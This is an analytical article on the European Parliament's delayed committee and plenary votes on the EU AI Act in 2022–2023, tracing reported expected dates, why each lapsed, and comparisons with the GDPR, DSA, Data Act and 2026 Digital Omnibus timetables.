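# Forecasting the European Parliament's AI Act committee vote: the expected dates of 2022–2023 and why they slipped

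## How a committee vote is scheduled in the European Parliament

In 2022 the two European Parliament committees in charge of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act planned to vote on it by the end of October, with a vote of the full Parliament in November, according to The Parliament Magazine. The committees voted on 11 May 2023, by 83 votes to 7 with 12 abstentions. The full Parliament voted on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions.

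The AI Act is an EU regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few practices and sets strict requirements for the systems it classes as high-risk. It became law in 2024. The European Parliament's online summary, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the Act's progress from the proposal of April 2021.

Official sources differ by one vote on the committee result. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) lists 83 members in favour by name, while its press release on the vote, *AI Act*, gives 84. The roll call is the better authority. *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023), from SCL, a British society for technology law, gives the plenary figures.

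The "committee vote" is the vote of 11 May, in which the lead committees adopted their joint report, the draft of Parliament's negotiating position. The "plenary vote" is the full Parliament's vote on that draft.

### The steps before the vote

An EU law such as the AI Act begins as a proposal from the European Commission, the EU's executive. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each work out a position on the proposal and then negotiate. Within Parliament, the President refers the proposal to a committee, which appoints one member as rapporteur to draft its report and lead work on the proposal. The other political groups name shadow rapporteurs to seek compromises on their behalf.

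The Commission published the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and Parliament spent most of the year deciding which committee should handle it. The coordinators of the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), the political groups' lead members on the committee, recorded the dispute in the European Parliament's *Pöytäkirja* (2022), the Finnish edition of the committee's minutes. Parliament announced in plenary on 8 June 2021 that the file had gone to IMCO. The Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE) asked to share it, the legal affairs and industry committees challenged IMCO's lead, and the culture committee wanted a formal role. On 8 October, the committee chairs recommended a joint procedure between IMCO and the legal affairs committee. The Conference of Presidents, made up of Parliament's President and the group leaders, overrode that advice on 1 December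 and chose IMCO and LIBE.

The European Parliament's *Rules of Procedure* (2023) give committees four weeks to bring a dispute over which committee leads to the committee chairs, and the Conference of Presidents six more weeks to settle it. The AI Act dispute took 25 weeks from the announcement in plenary, so even a written time limit is weak evidence of when Parliament will act. Parliament has since changed its referral rules, and from July 2024 its President could send a proposal to as many as three committees acting jointly (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2024). But in *Committees' dispute on AI Act amendments solved by EU Parliament*, Bertuzzi (2025) reported another dispute over which committee would lead on changes to the same law.

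Under the joint procedure, the two committees had to produce one report, then examine it and vote on it together, with both chairs presiding. Every date therefore had to suit both committees. The rapporteurs were Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, for IMCO and Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian from the liberal Renew group, for LIBE. The committees held their first joint meeting on 25 January 2022. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) announced this meeting as the start of the parliamentary work.

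The rapporteurs released their draft report on 20 April 2022, according to AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decision-making. Members then had until 18 May to table amendments, but the two chairs extended the deadline by two weeks. This put the rapporteurs' ambitious schedule at risk, according to Table.Media's *AI Act* (2022). Members tabled about 3,000 amendments, which the committees debated on 30 June, as Agence Europe reported.

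Other committees could also affect the timetable. The European Parliament's *Protokoll* (2022), the Estonian minutes of a joint hearing in March 2022, lists five that were due to give opinions: environment, industry, transport, culture and legal affairs. The lead committee sets a deadline for these opinions and cannot reach its final conclusions until that deadline has passed. It must also agree the timetable with any committee that has the stronger status of "associated committee", as industry, culture and legal affairs did here. The legal affairs committee approved its opinion on 5 September 2022, eight weeks before the end of October, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, opinion report by Axel Voss adopted by European Parliament committee* (2022).

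The groups then negotiate compromise amendments, which is the slowest part of the process. Each compromise replaces a whole batch of competing amendments with one agreed text, so that the committee does not have to vote on thousands one by one. Staff of the members and groups go through the wording in technical meetings. The rapporteurs and shadows then meet, at what Brussels calls the political level, to settle the points that staff cannot. The two kinds of meeting alternate until the text is complete, and an outsider can sometimes count how many remain. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) of 12 April, for example, listed three technical meetings and three meetings of shadow rapporteurs for the following two weeks.

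When the committees met jointly on 26 October 2022, a vote was supposed to be near, but they still seemed far from one. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) record that the meeting lasted 46 minutes, that members considered compromise amendments, and that the chairs left the timing of the next joint meeting open.

A quarter of a committee's members must be present for a vote. Members normally vote on amendments by show of hands, and the final vote is a roll call. The outcome is usually not in much doubt by then. The political groups reached their deal on the AI Act on 27 April 2023, and a Parliament official told Euractiv (*MEPs seal the deal on Artificial Intelligence Act*) that all groups now had to support the compromise and could not table alternatives. The committees voted fourteen days later. Probably the most useful fact for a forecaster is that the date of the vote depends on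 when the groups reach a deal, which no agenda sets in advance.

### After the committee vote

The committees tabled their report for plenary on 22 May 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), an entry in the European Parliament's legislative database. On 14 June the plenary approved the text and sent the file back to the committees for negotiations with the Council. These negotiations, called trilogues, also included the Commission and ran from June to December 2023. They ended in a provisional agreement on 9 December, and Parliament gave its final approval in March 2024.

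A committee can move faster by deciding to open negotiations on the basis of its own report. The President announces the decision at the next plenary session, and the plenary votes on it only if enough members or groups ask for a vote by the end of the following day. Some laws therefore go to trilogue without a plenary vote like the one on 14 June, so a forecasting question about "Parliament's position" should specify which step would settle it.

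### Who sets the date, and what it costs to move it

The committee chair formally schedules the vote. Under the European Parliament's rules, the chair convenes the committee and submits a draft agenda, which the members adopt or change when the meeting opens. For the AI Act, this meant two chairs, Anna Cavazzini of IMCO and Juan Fernando López Aguilar of LIBE. The coordinators prepare decisions on procedure and can take some of them on the committee's behalf.

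In practice, the committee chairs cannot schedule a vote until the rapporteurs have a text, so the date depends first on the rapporteurs' timetable. The rapporteurs presented a revised plan in March 2023, according to Table.Media's *New roadmap for the AI Act in parliament* (2023), and set further meetings a month later. A large political group has no formal power over the date, but it can delay the vote by withholding its agreement, because rapporteurs want a majority that will hold in the plenary vote.

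EU law sets no time limit for Parliament's first reading of a bill, the stage the AI Act was at, and missing a target date carries no penalty, so a committee vote is easy to postpone at this stage. A second reading, by contrast, must finish within three months, or four with an extension. A new date must suit both committees, but they have some flexibility. For example, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) of 10 May placed the committee vote in Strasbourg, where Parliament was holding its plenary session that week, although committees ordinarily meet in Brussels.

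Delay does more harm as other dates come to depend on the vote. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, and after that the trilogues could not start only because Parliament had not adopted its own. European elections were due in June 2024, and a file still open at that point would pass to a new Parliament with new members. Tudorache pressed this point in an interview on the eve of the committee vote, Agence Europe's *Despite "major battles" ahead, Dragoș Tudorache stresses need to complete future inter-institutional* negotiations. In October 2022 the elections were still twenty months away. MEPs therefore seem less bound by a date they name early in a parliamentary term than by one they name near the end.

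### Three kinds of expected date

A date on a published agenda means that the chairs have called a meeting and listed the vote. Members can still delay the vote by changing the agenda at the start of the meeting or by asking the rapporteur for a new draft. But by then a room and interpreters are booked, and the negotiators normally believe they have an agreed text.

A rapporteur's target date is a plan for when the vote could happen if the remaining meetings go well. Rapporteurs have a reason to name an early date even when they doubt it, because a deadline puts pressure on the other political groups to settle.

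A journalist who calls a vote "expected" may be relying on either of these, and the word does not reliably show which. In spring 2023, Mangin wrote in *AI Act, MEPs fine-tune their position ahead of a vote* that the committees were "expected" to decide on 26 April and that the plenary vote "could" follow on 31 May. Table.Media described the committee vote as "scheduled" for the same day, provided the negotiators reached an agreement, but they did not reach one in time. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT*, which announced the postponement, still used "scheduled". About a week later, Euractiv used the same word for 11 May. By then the groups had a deal, and the vote took place on that date.

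Table.Media's *New negotiation dates for the AI Act* (2023) reported that on 21 April, before the deal, representatives of several groups thought a vote on 11 May was realistic. This is better evidence than a rapporteur's target alone, because it came from people who could have blocked the date.

### How the plenary calendar changes a delay

A committee can meet in most working weeks, but the plenary usually meets once a month, with some short extra sessions in Brussels and a long gap in August. The Conference of Presidents draws up the plenary's agenda. A report that misses one session has to wait for the next, so a delay in committee rarely delays the plenary vote by the same number of days.

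Suppose plenary sessions are T days apart and the committee vote is planned for s days before the last date on which the report could still make its session. A committee delay of d days doesn't move the plenary vote if d is at most s, but a slightly longer delay moves it by the full T days. If s is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and T, a delay shorter than T postpones the plenary vote with probability d/T, so the average postponement is (d/T) × T = d. With sessions four weeks apart, a one-week committee delay has a one-in-four chance of postponing the plenary vote by four weeks and otherwise doesn't affect it. The calendar therefore leaves the average delay unchanged, but the plenary vote either stays on schedule or moves by a full interval between sessions. Rapporteurs in a hurry probably face longer average delays, because they aim for the earliest possible session and leave themselves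 little time to spare.

In spring 2023 the delays happened to be short. The committee vote moved 15 days, from 26 April to 11 May. The plenary vote moved only 14 days, from 31 May to 14 June, because a short Brussels session and a full Strasbourg session fell two weeks apart.

The interval between the committee and plenary votes is partly a matter of choice. It was 34 days for the AI Act. In March 2026, the same two committees voted on a package of amendments to the Act eight days before the expected plenary vote, according to Inside Privacy (2026). Except in urgent cases, the rules require only that members have the text 24 hours before they vote on it.

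### Who reported the dates

Most of the dates reached the public through a small specialist press. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the Act for the Brussels news site Euractiv, had unusually good access to documents and people. In January 2024 he leaked a draft of the final text. Agence Europe, which publishes a daily bulletin on the EU institutions, interviewed the rapporteurs. Table.Media, a German publisher of professional briefings, relied on the rapporteurs' timetables, group representatives and, at least once, a tweet by Kai Zenner, who worked for Axel Voss, the legal affairs committee's rapporteur on the Act. Reuters covered the story for general readers.

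Reporting based on access to negotiators shows what they believed, but they can misjudge their own file. The rapporteurs had warned Agence Europe that the outcome in committee could be close, but the ban on biometric identification then passed by 58 votes to 10, with 36 abstentions.

Second-hand reports lose detail. Euractiv described its source as a Parliament official, but Digital Watch's *European Parliament moves closer to adoption of AI Act* (2023) called the same person a Member of Parliament. That difference would matter to anyone judging how much the source could know or decide. The outlets also all relied on the same two rapporteurs, a few shadow rapporteurs and their staff, so when Agence Europe and Table.Media both gave 26 April as the date, the second report added little to the first.

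## The dates reported for the AI Act vote and why each one lapsed

Negotiators and journalists named the end of October 2022, the end of March 2023 and 26 April 2023 as dates for the committee vote, but each passed without one. The vote took place on the fourth date, 11 May. An earlier hope had already failed. In December 2021 Euroconsumers, a group of consumer organisations, had been optimistic that Parliament might have a first position by the summer break of 2022, according to its *What's next for the EU Artificial Intelligence Act?* (2022).

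Several reports do not specify which vote they mean. *AI Regulation in Europe*, an October 2022 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gave November for a vote by "the EU Parliament". That fits the plenary date then in circulation, but readers could easily mistake it for a new committee date. Bracy's *A look at European Parliament's AI Act negotiations*, published in November 2022 by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, reported that Parliament aimed to vote in the first quarter of 2023. In the same article, Voss's aide Kai Zenner gave separate dates for the committees and the plenary. In January 2023 Laura Caroli, a parliamentary assistant who led the technical negotiations, said that Parliament wanted the Act "voted on by March", according to AI Business' *EU's AI Act Agreement Expected by March, CES Speaker Reveals*.

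The most misleading date is probably the one in a Reuters (2023) report of 16 February, which put a vote "at the European Parliament" at the end of March, with negotiations with member states to follow. Those negotiations normally follow the plenary vote, but Sasdelli's *Artificial intelligence*, a briefing from the law firm Bird & Bird, gave the end of March for the committee vote and 17–20 April for the plenary. The Reuters date was 41 days too early if it meant the committee vote and 75 days too early if it meant the plenary.

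The table lists the main reports in order. The slip is the number of days between the expected date and the vote. Where a source named a period, the count starts on the last day of that period, or on 15 March for "mid-March".

| Date of report | Source | Wording | Expected committee vote | Expected plenary vote | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | PYMNTS | "in late October" | Late October 2022 | November 2022 | Committee 192 days late, plenary 196 |
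| Second half of 2022 (undated) | The Parliament Magazine | "by the end of October as scheduled" | End of October 2022 | November 2022 | Committee 192 days late, plenary 196 |
| October 2022 | Morrison Foerster | "expected to vote" | Vote not specified | Vote not specified (November 2022) | Missed on either reading |
| November 2022 | Bracy | "sometime in the first quarter of 2023" | Vote not specified | Vote not specified | Missed on either reading |
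| November 2022 | Zenner, in Bracy | "by early-to-mid March" | Early to mid-March 2023 | End of March 2023 | Committee 57 days late, plenary 75 |
| January 2023 | AI Business | "voted on by March" | Vote not specified | Vote not specified | Missed on either reading |
| 12 February 2023 | Table.Media | "scheduled for March" | March 2023 | Not given | Committee 41 days late |
| 16 February 2023 | Reuters | "at the end of March" | Vote not specified | Vote not specified | Missed on either reading |
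| Early 2023 (undated) | Sasdelli | "by the end of March 2023" | End of March 2023 | 17–20 April 2023 | Committee 41 days late, plenary 55 |
| Early April 2023 | Mangin | "expected to decide" | 26 April 2023 | 31 May 2023 | Committee 15 days late, plenary 14 |
| 12 April 2023 | Table.Media | "If negotiators reach an agreement" | 26 April 2023 | 31 May 2023 | Committee 15 days late, plenary 14 |
| About 20 April 2023 | Agence Europe | "aim to reach an internal agreement by 11 May" | 11 May 2023 | Not given | Kept |
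| About 27 April 2023 | Euractiv | "scheduled on 11 May" | 11 May 2023 | Mid-June 2023 | Both kept |

Table.Media's report of 12 April gave 31 May as the date of a vote by the "full committee", evidently meaning the plenary. Euractiv's article *AI Act: European Parliament headed for key committee vote at end of April* also gave 26 April for the committee vote.

### October 2022

*EU Parliament Discusses AI Act With Agreement in Sight*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, reported the October date in May. That date left the groups four months, including August, to negotiate after the debate on the amendments.

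Table.Media's *AI Regulation* (2022) then counted more than 3,300 amendments. According to Bracy, this was a few hundred more than Parliament had received on the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. On 1 July Table.Media called the timetable "sporting" and thought it would make compromise harder. Four days later, Simmons & Simmons' *EU AI Act* (2022), another law firm's bulletin, gave autumn as the date for Parliament's amendments and added that this could slip. Most later reports of the October date did not include such a warning, although the number of amendments was public by then. The committees giving opinions were also running late, and the legal affairs committee postponed its vote until after the summer.

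The rapporteurs started with the least controversial parts of the Act. eco, a German internet industry association, followed the talks in a newsletter that drew on Euractiv and the French outlet Contexte. In early September, eco's *Highlights from the Past Weeks* described a batch of compromise amendments on the obligations for high-risk systems, technical standards and the procedures of supervisory bodies. These went through with small changes.

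Agreeing on the easy articles first is a sensible way to negotiate, since it shortens the list and gets the groups used to reaching agreement. But it can mislead forecasters, because the share of the text that is closed will then overstate how much of the work is done.

At the joint meeting of 26 October, which ended without a vote, Tudorache listed what the groups had settled, including the chapter on standards and certificates and most of the chapter on high-risk obligations. They also had a majority on fines. He acknowledged that the most difficult discussions were still to come, according to eco's *Highlights from the Past Week*, which called the work "halfway through" in a heading.

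The word "halfway" in that heading turned out to be nearly exact. The rapporteurs had released their draft report 189 days before the meeting, and the groups reached their deal 183 days after it. This was partly luck, but a reader who took "halfway" literally would have expected the deal at the start of May 2023, later than anyone quoted in the press at the time predicted.

The negotiators next aimed for a compromise by the end of the year. Table.Media reported on 15 December that this had been too optimistic, after a political meeting the day before ended without decisions.

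### March 2023

The first quarter of 2023 was already the target for the vote when the year-end target lapsed. It looked tight from the start. In Bracy's article, Tudorache said the groups were "at the start of this conversation" about the Act's risk categories and would spend some time on it. Zenner expected a vote by mid-March but called the timeline tight.

On 6 February, Mukherjee and Foo (2023) reported in *EU lawmakers aim for common position on draft AI rules* that Tudorache hoped for a common position by early March. He said the work had taken "slightly longer" than he first thought, and he acknowledged that some people would find him optimistic. The earlier date, the end of October, had passed 98 days before. The same week, PYMNTS, citing Euractiv, reported that the rapporteurs hoped to close the negotiations within days.

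According to eco, Voss, a negotiator for the European People's Party (EPP), wanted more time. The EPP is the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament. Benifei had told the IAPP conference that the two rapporteurs' groups, the second and third largest, were together "almost a majority". Because they still needed support from other groups, Voss's remark was better evidence about the date than the rapporteurs' hopes.

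The rapporteurs called the shadow rapporteurs to a five-hour meeting in Strasbourg, after three long technical meetings the week before. Table.Media's *Negotiations on AI Act continue* (2023) and eco both date the Strasbourg meeting to Wednesday 15 February. Reuters, citing four people familiar with the matter, described a deadlock. Three groups told Table.Media that members had agreed on no compromises, although participants also spoke of convergence. eco reported only that the negotiators had got through half the agenda.

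Whichever account is right, the rapporteurs gave up on a political meeting in mid-March and scheduled more technical ones to avoid repeating the experience. According to eco, the next political meeting might follow in late March or early April, depending on progress. About three weeks before the end of March, a committee vote by that date was no longer realistic, and anyone following the meetings could have lowered their forecast then.

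### 26 April 2023

The spring timetable was more concrete. Agence Europe's *MEPs hold more meetings to reach common position on artificial intelligence legislation* (2023) listed two technical meetings and three rapporteurs' meetings between 22 March and 19 April. By then the groups had discussed 14 sets of compromise amendments and agreed on the definition of AI. On 29 March they decided that every user of a high-risk system would have to assess its impact, as Mangin reported. On 13 April, according to Euractiv, they settled several more critical parts of the text but still disagreed over which uses to ban.

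The last political meeting was due on 19 April, one week before the vote, and the schedule had no spare meeting after it. The rapporteurs cancelled it that day and held another technical meeting instead. Wallace (2023), in *AI Act talks in European Parliament will continue into May*, attributed the cancellation to slow progress at the technical level and ruled out a vote before May. Negotiators also told Table.Media that too many details were still open.

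The deal came eight days after the cancelled April meeting, even though a cancellation sounds like worse news than a failed meeting. In February the negotiators had met for five hours on a text that wasn't ready. In April they finished more of the text first.

### The deal of 27 April

The political groups reached a common position on Thursday 27 April, the day after the committees had been due to vote. Mangin, in *European Parliament political groups agree on a common position*, noted that Parliament had postponed the vote several times and that it was now expected on 11 May.

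The new date was much more likely to hold than the earlier ones because the groups had agreed not to table alternative amendments. Otherwise, a group that disliked part of the compromise could have reopened it in committee, and the others would have had reason to wait until they had counted votes. According to Euractiv, only the EPP had a partial exception. It could still try to change the ban on using biometric identification on recorded material, but it promised not to table "key" votes, those that might threaten its support for the whole law.

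The groups reached the deal by trading concessions. Two weeks earlier, negotiators had floated a ban on AI tools for general monitoring of private communications. The EPP opposed it, and the other groups dropped it. In return, the EPP agreed to extend the ban on biometric identification beyond real-time use. Under the deal, police could search recordings only for serious crimes and with a judge's prior approval.

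On 10 May Table.Media still called the compromise "rickety", but the committees adopted it by a large majority on 11 May.

### How much of the delay ChatGPT explains

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By then the October date had lapsed and the target had moved to the first quarter of 2023, so ChatGPT cannot have caused that first and longest postponement.

The committees voted 192 days after 31 October. The first 151 of those days ran to 31 March, the end of the quarter negotiators were already aiming for. Four months of that period came after the release of ChatGPT, but the negotiators had already planned to use them. The delay therefore exceeded the earlier expectation by at most about 41 days, or a fifth of the total.

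This ceiling depends on where the count starts. Measured from Zenner's mid-March date, the excess is 57 days, or 30% of the total. But the end of March was only a target, and the groups had no deal behind it. They had already missed October before ChatGPT was released, so they would quite possibly have missed March without it too. The true share is therefore more likely below a fifth than above it.

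The 41-day delay consists of 26 days, from 31 March to 26 April, and 15 days, from 26 April to 11 May. The evidence that ChatGPT caused the first part of the delay is weak. According to Euractiv, the agenda for the February meeting covered the definition of AI, the scope of the law, prohibited practices and high-risk categories. All of these had already been in dispute in 2022. The negotiations did also cover generative AI, as a compromise that the rapporteurs circulated on 6 February classed AI-generated text that readers could mistake for human writing as high-risk. But the rapporteurs were still drafting their main proposals on general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can serve many purposes, in March, so the groups can hardly have deadlocked over those proposals in February. The unfinished text may still have held up later meetings.

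The evidence is better for the last 15 days. Agence Europe reported that new systems such as ChatGPT had led MEPs to reconsider their plans and postpone the 26 April vote. Wallace and Table.Media blamed unfinished technical work and did not link the delay to ChatGPT. Both explanations may be right, because the rules on general-purpose AI were among the newest parts of the text and staff had had the least time to check them. Mangin reported after the deal that MEPs felt they had more to do on general-purpose AI and that some preferred a separate law.

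Even so, the dispute over general-purpose AI predated ChatGPT. In May 2022, according to PYMNTS, some members wanted to exclude it from the law altogether. By October the Council's presidency was proposing that the Commission set rules for it later, in separate acts. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 contained requirements for such systems, as Sasdelli explained, so Parliament would have needed a position of its own even without ChatGPT. ChatGPT changed the content of that position. The final text had separate duties for foundation models, with fines of up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, according to Agence Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament*. The Commission's proposal had not covered these models.

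ChatGPT may also have saved some time. On 12 April Table.Media cited the rapid development of language models as a reason for Parliament to hurry. It seems reasonable to estimate that ChatGPT added a net two or three weeks to a delay of more than six months, though the sources don't support a firm figure.

### The older disputes

Most of the delay must therefore have come from disagreements that already existed in 2022. Some lasted longer than others, which helps to tell them apart.

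The definition of AI determined how much ordinary software the law would cover. Zenner called a narrow definition his side's red line, while campaigners at the digital rights group Access Now thought it would make the law a "paper tiger". The negotiators postponed the question again in February. In March they moved to the definition used by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and by early April the groups had agreed on it. Disagreement over the definition may have contributed to the missed March date, but it can't explain the missed April date.

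The high-risk categories took longer to agree on. The Commission had proposed applying the strict rules automatically to any system on a list of sensitive uses. The groups agreed that a listed system would count as high-risk only if it also posed a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The Greens secured an environmental criterion for systems that run infrastructure such as energy grids, and the centre-left got the recommendation systems of very large online platforms added to the list. These concessions came in the final bargaining, and a group that expects a concession at the end has little reason to settle its other demands early.

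Disputes over biometric identification and the wider list of banned uses probably delayed the deal most. The two rapporteurs disagreed. The Parliament Magazine reported in 2022 that Benifei argued for a ban without exceptions on biometric identification in public spaces, while Tudorache warned against making the list of prohibited practices too long. In January 2023, before the deadlocked meeting, AI Business attributed Parliament's slow progress to arguments over biometrics. In April the banned uses were still the subject most likely to split members, and the groups settled them only through the exchange over private communications.

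Even then the agreement on biometrics was incomplete. On the eve of the committee vote, Benifei told Agence Europe that members would vote separately on the ban because it was not part of the compromise.

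## How other EU votes kept to their expected dates

Committees also voted late on two earlier large digital laws. In 2013 LIBE voted on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) almost six months after its end-of-April target. In 2021 IMCO voted five weeks late on the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. But in March 2026 the two committees voted jointly on changes to the AI Act on the day they had planned.

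Those changes are the Digital Omnibus on AI (the Omnibus). The table compares expected and actual dates for the Omnibus, three other laws and the AI Act's final plenary vote in 2024. An expected date counts as kept if the vote took place within the expected period.

| Step | Date of report | Expected date | Actual date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, committee vote | By March 2013 | End of April 2013 | 21 October 2013 | 174 days late |
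| GDPR, committee vote | March 2013 | 29 May 2013 | 21 October 2013 | 145 days late |
| GDPR, committee vote | May 2013 | Before the summer break | 21 October 2013 | About 12 weeks late |
| GDPR, committee vote | June 2013 | September or October 2013 | 21 October 2013 | Kept |
| DSA, committee vote | By October 2021 | 8 November 2021 | 14 December 2021 | 36 days late |
| DSA, committee vote | Autumn 2021 | 9 December 2021 | 14 December 2021 | 5 days late |
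| DSA, committee vote | Early December 2021 | 14 December 2021 | 14 December 2021 | Kept |
| Data Act, committee vote | January 2023 | 9 February 2023 | 9 February 2023 | Kept |
| AI Act, final plenary vote | By early 2024 | April 2024 | 13 March 2024 | About a month early |
| Omnibus, first committee vote | February 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | Kept |
| Omnibus, first plenary vote | February 2026 | 25 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 | 1 day late |
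| Omnibus, deal with the Council | January 2026 | April 2026 at the earliest | 7 May 2026 | 7 days after the end of April |
| Omnibus, final committee vote | May 2026 | 2 June 2026 | 2 June 2026 | Kept |
| Omnibus, final plenary vote | February 2026 | June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | Kept |
| Omnibus, entry into force | February 2026 | 1 August 2026 | 27 July 2026 | 5 days early |

### Three earlier digital laws

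The GDPR is the closest match to the AI Act. On 20 March 2013 LIBE went through 3,133 amendments to the draft report by its rapporteur, Jan Philipp Albrecht of the Greens, according to Agence Europe's *Vote postponed after 3133 personal data amendments introduced* (2013). Albrecht had to reduce them to 100 compromise amendments, and LIBE moved the vote from the end of April to 29 May, as Inside Privacy's *European Parliament’s Lead Committee for the Proposed EU General Data Protection Regulation* (2013) reported.

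LIBE dropped that date in less than seven weeks. Hunton's *LIBE Committee Postpones Vote on Amendments* (2013), a law firm's bulletin, reports that on 6 May Albrecht said the other negotiators needed more time for the amendments and that he now aimed for a vote before the summer break. In June LIBE gave up that goal as well. The committee voted on 21 October, the date that Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s Lead Committee Will Vote on EU Data Protection Regulation* (2013) had given in advance. SCL reported the result as 49 votes to 1, with 3 abstentions.

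When LIBE chose 29 May for its GDPR vote, it allowed about 70 days after the presentation of the amendments, but the vote came after 215. The AI Act drew a similar number of amendments, and the committees voted 315 days after debating them in June 2022. A forecast based on the GDPR's 215 days would have put the AI Act committee vote at the end of January 2023, which was 100 days too early but three months closer to the actual date than the October target.

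The DSA vote slipped by less. IMCO had scheduled it for 8 November 2021, but *‘Historic’ EU platform legislation still divides lawmakers after vote delayed* (Newman and Gil, 2021) reported that in late October members were still divided over targeted advertising and liability for illegal content. In November, according to eco, all the shadow rapporteurs rejected rapporteur Christel Schaldemose's proposed time limits for deleting content.

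The next date, 9 December, appeared on IMCO's draft agenda with the note "to be confirmed". Schaldemose presented new compromise proposals on 29 November, and IMCO moved the vote to 14 December to allow more negotiation, according to Table.Media's *DSA* (2021). The committee adopted the report on 14 December by 36 votes to 7, with 2 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament Committee adopts Christel Schaldemose’s draft report on DSA proposal* recorded. Despite the further five-day delay, the report could still go to the January plenary session.

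Parliament's industry committee voted on the Data Act, a law on access to data from connected products, on 9 February 2023. That was the date eco had given about two weeks earlier, when two other committees had adopted their opinions and LIBE was about to vote on its opinion. The industry committee also adopted its report on digital identity that day, within about three weeks of its negotiators reaching a political agreement in the second half of January.

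### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to postpone the AI Act's strict requirements for high-risk systems. Many of these were due to apply from 2 August 2026. If the Omnibus was not law by then, companies would have to comply with rules that the EU was about to delay.

Reports in January 2026 disagreed about how quickly Parliament would act on the AI Act changes. On 16 January Szczepanski (2026), in *AI Act Omnibus*, wrote that Parliament had chosen to take its time and that LIBE's rapporteur, Michael McNamara, would not act hastily. Eleven days later Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU lawmakers pick up speed on AI Act changes*, described a rapid timetable, with a first redraft the following week and a deal with the Council as early as April. Bertuzzi's report was the better guide, because the August deadline limited how long McNamara could take,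 however he wanted to work.

By February, the industry association European Outdoor Group could list expected dates for nearly every step. Its *Publication of the IMCO-LIBE draft report and amendments on the AI Omnibus* gave 18 March for the committee vote, 25 March for the plenary (still to be confirmed), March and April for the trilogues, June for the final plenary vote and 1 August for entry into force.

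The committees voted 101 to 9, with 8 abstentions, on 18 March, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. The vote came 119 days after the Commission's proposal, whereas the AI Act had taken 750 days to reach the same point. The plenary voted on 26 March, one day after the provisional date.

The fast pace raised doubts about whether IMCO and LIBE could take proper account of the opinions of two other committees, as Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus* two days before the committee vote.

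The timetable nearly broke down in the trilogues. Negotiators met on 28 April for what was meant to be the last political session but parted after 12 hours without a deal, according to The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). They disagreed over AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as machinery and medical devices. Parliament's centre-right, backed by Germany, wanted these products to follow sectoral rules instead of the AI Act, but several member states and the centre-left objected. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101* noted that the two sides had not set a date to resume.

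They reached a deal on 7 May, nine days after the failed session. In 2023 the political groups had settled the AI Act eight days after cancelling a meeting. Two cases are too few for a rule, but in both a forecaster who reacted to the bad news by adding a month or more would have been wrong. The deal came a week after the end of April, the month given in Bertuzzi's report, but it met the Cypriot Council presidency's target of an agreed text in May, which Inside Privacy had reported in March.

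The remaining votes took place on their expected dates. On 13 May, Agence Europe's *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package* (2026) gave 2 June for the committee vote and the June session for the plenary. The committees approved the deal on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *Provisional agreement on ‘digital omnibus’ gets green light* (2026). The plenary approved it on 16 June. The European Parliament reported 423 votes in favour, down from 569 in March, and 174 abstentions, up from 23. Even a text with much less support could therefore keep its date once the negotiators had agreed on it.

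The Council adopted the law on 29 June. The EU published it on 24 July, which Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* describes as "at the very last minute". It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

The law took 81 days to go from deal to entry into force. At that pace, a deal on 14 May would have put the law into force after 2 August. The institutions could probably have saved some time, since the committees took 26 days to vote on the deal and publication came 25 days after the Council adopted the law, but the margin was still smaller than the run of kept dates suggests.

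### What separates kept dates from missed ones

An existing political deal is the clearest sign that a vote will take place by its expected date. Five votes on the AI Act or its amendments followed a deal: the committee vote in May 2023, the plenary vote in June 2023, the final plenary vote in 2024 and the two votes in June 2026. Each took place by the date expected once the deal was reached.

The 2024 vote came a month early. Parliament had originally planned it for April, according to the law firm Slaughter and May, but IAPP reported that the draft agenda moved it to 13 March. The date was brought forward even though France and Germany had been seeking late changes to the text. *Why EU lawmakers won’t allow the AI Act to fall*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, explained at the time that adoption after a trilogue deal is normally routine because the institutions have already built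 a consensus.

In the first committee votes on the GDPR, the DSA, the AI Act and the Omnibus, at least 80% of the members who took part voted in favour. This also suggests that committees would rather wait for broad agreement than hold a close vote on time.

However, a vote can keep to its date even if the date is set before a deal is finished. IMCO chose 14 December for the DSA when its negotiators still had a political meeting to hold. The Omnibus date of 18 March was public in February, when members had only just tabled their amendments. It is the most impressive kept date in the table, and the legal deadline probably largely explains why it held.

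A deadline of this kind works because missing it would hurt the people who could cause the delay. Majorities in Parliament and the Council both wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, so both stood to lose if 2 August passed without a law. But if the centre-left had preferred the original rules to any deal on offer, the deadline would have strengthened its bargaining position, because it could have got its way by refusing to agree. A forecaster therefore needs to know what happens if the deadline passes without a deal, and whether anyone with the power to block a deal would prefer that outcome.

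The deadline also had more effect on the timing of the final votes than on the negotiations before them. The negotiators missed a chance to reach a deal in April, but they had left enough time for the final votes in June.

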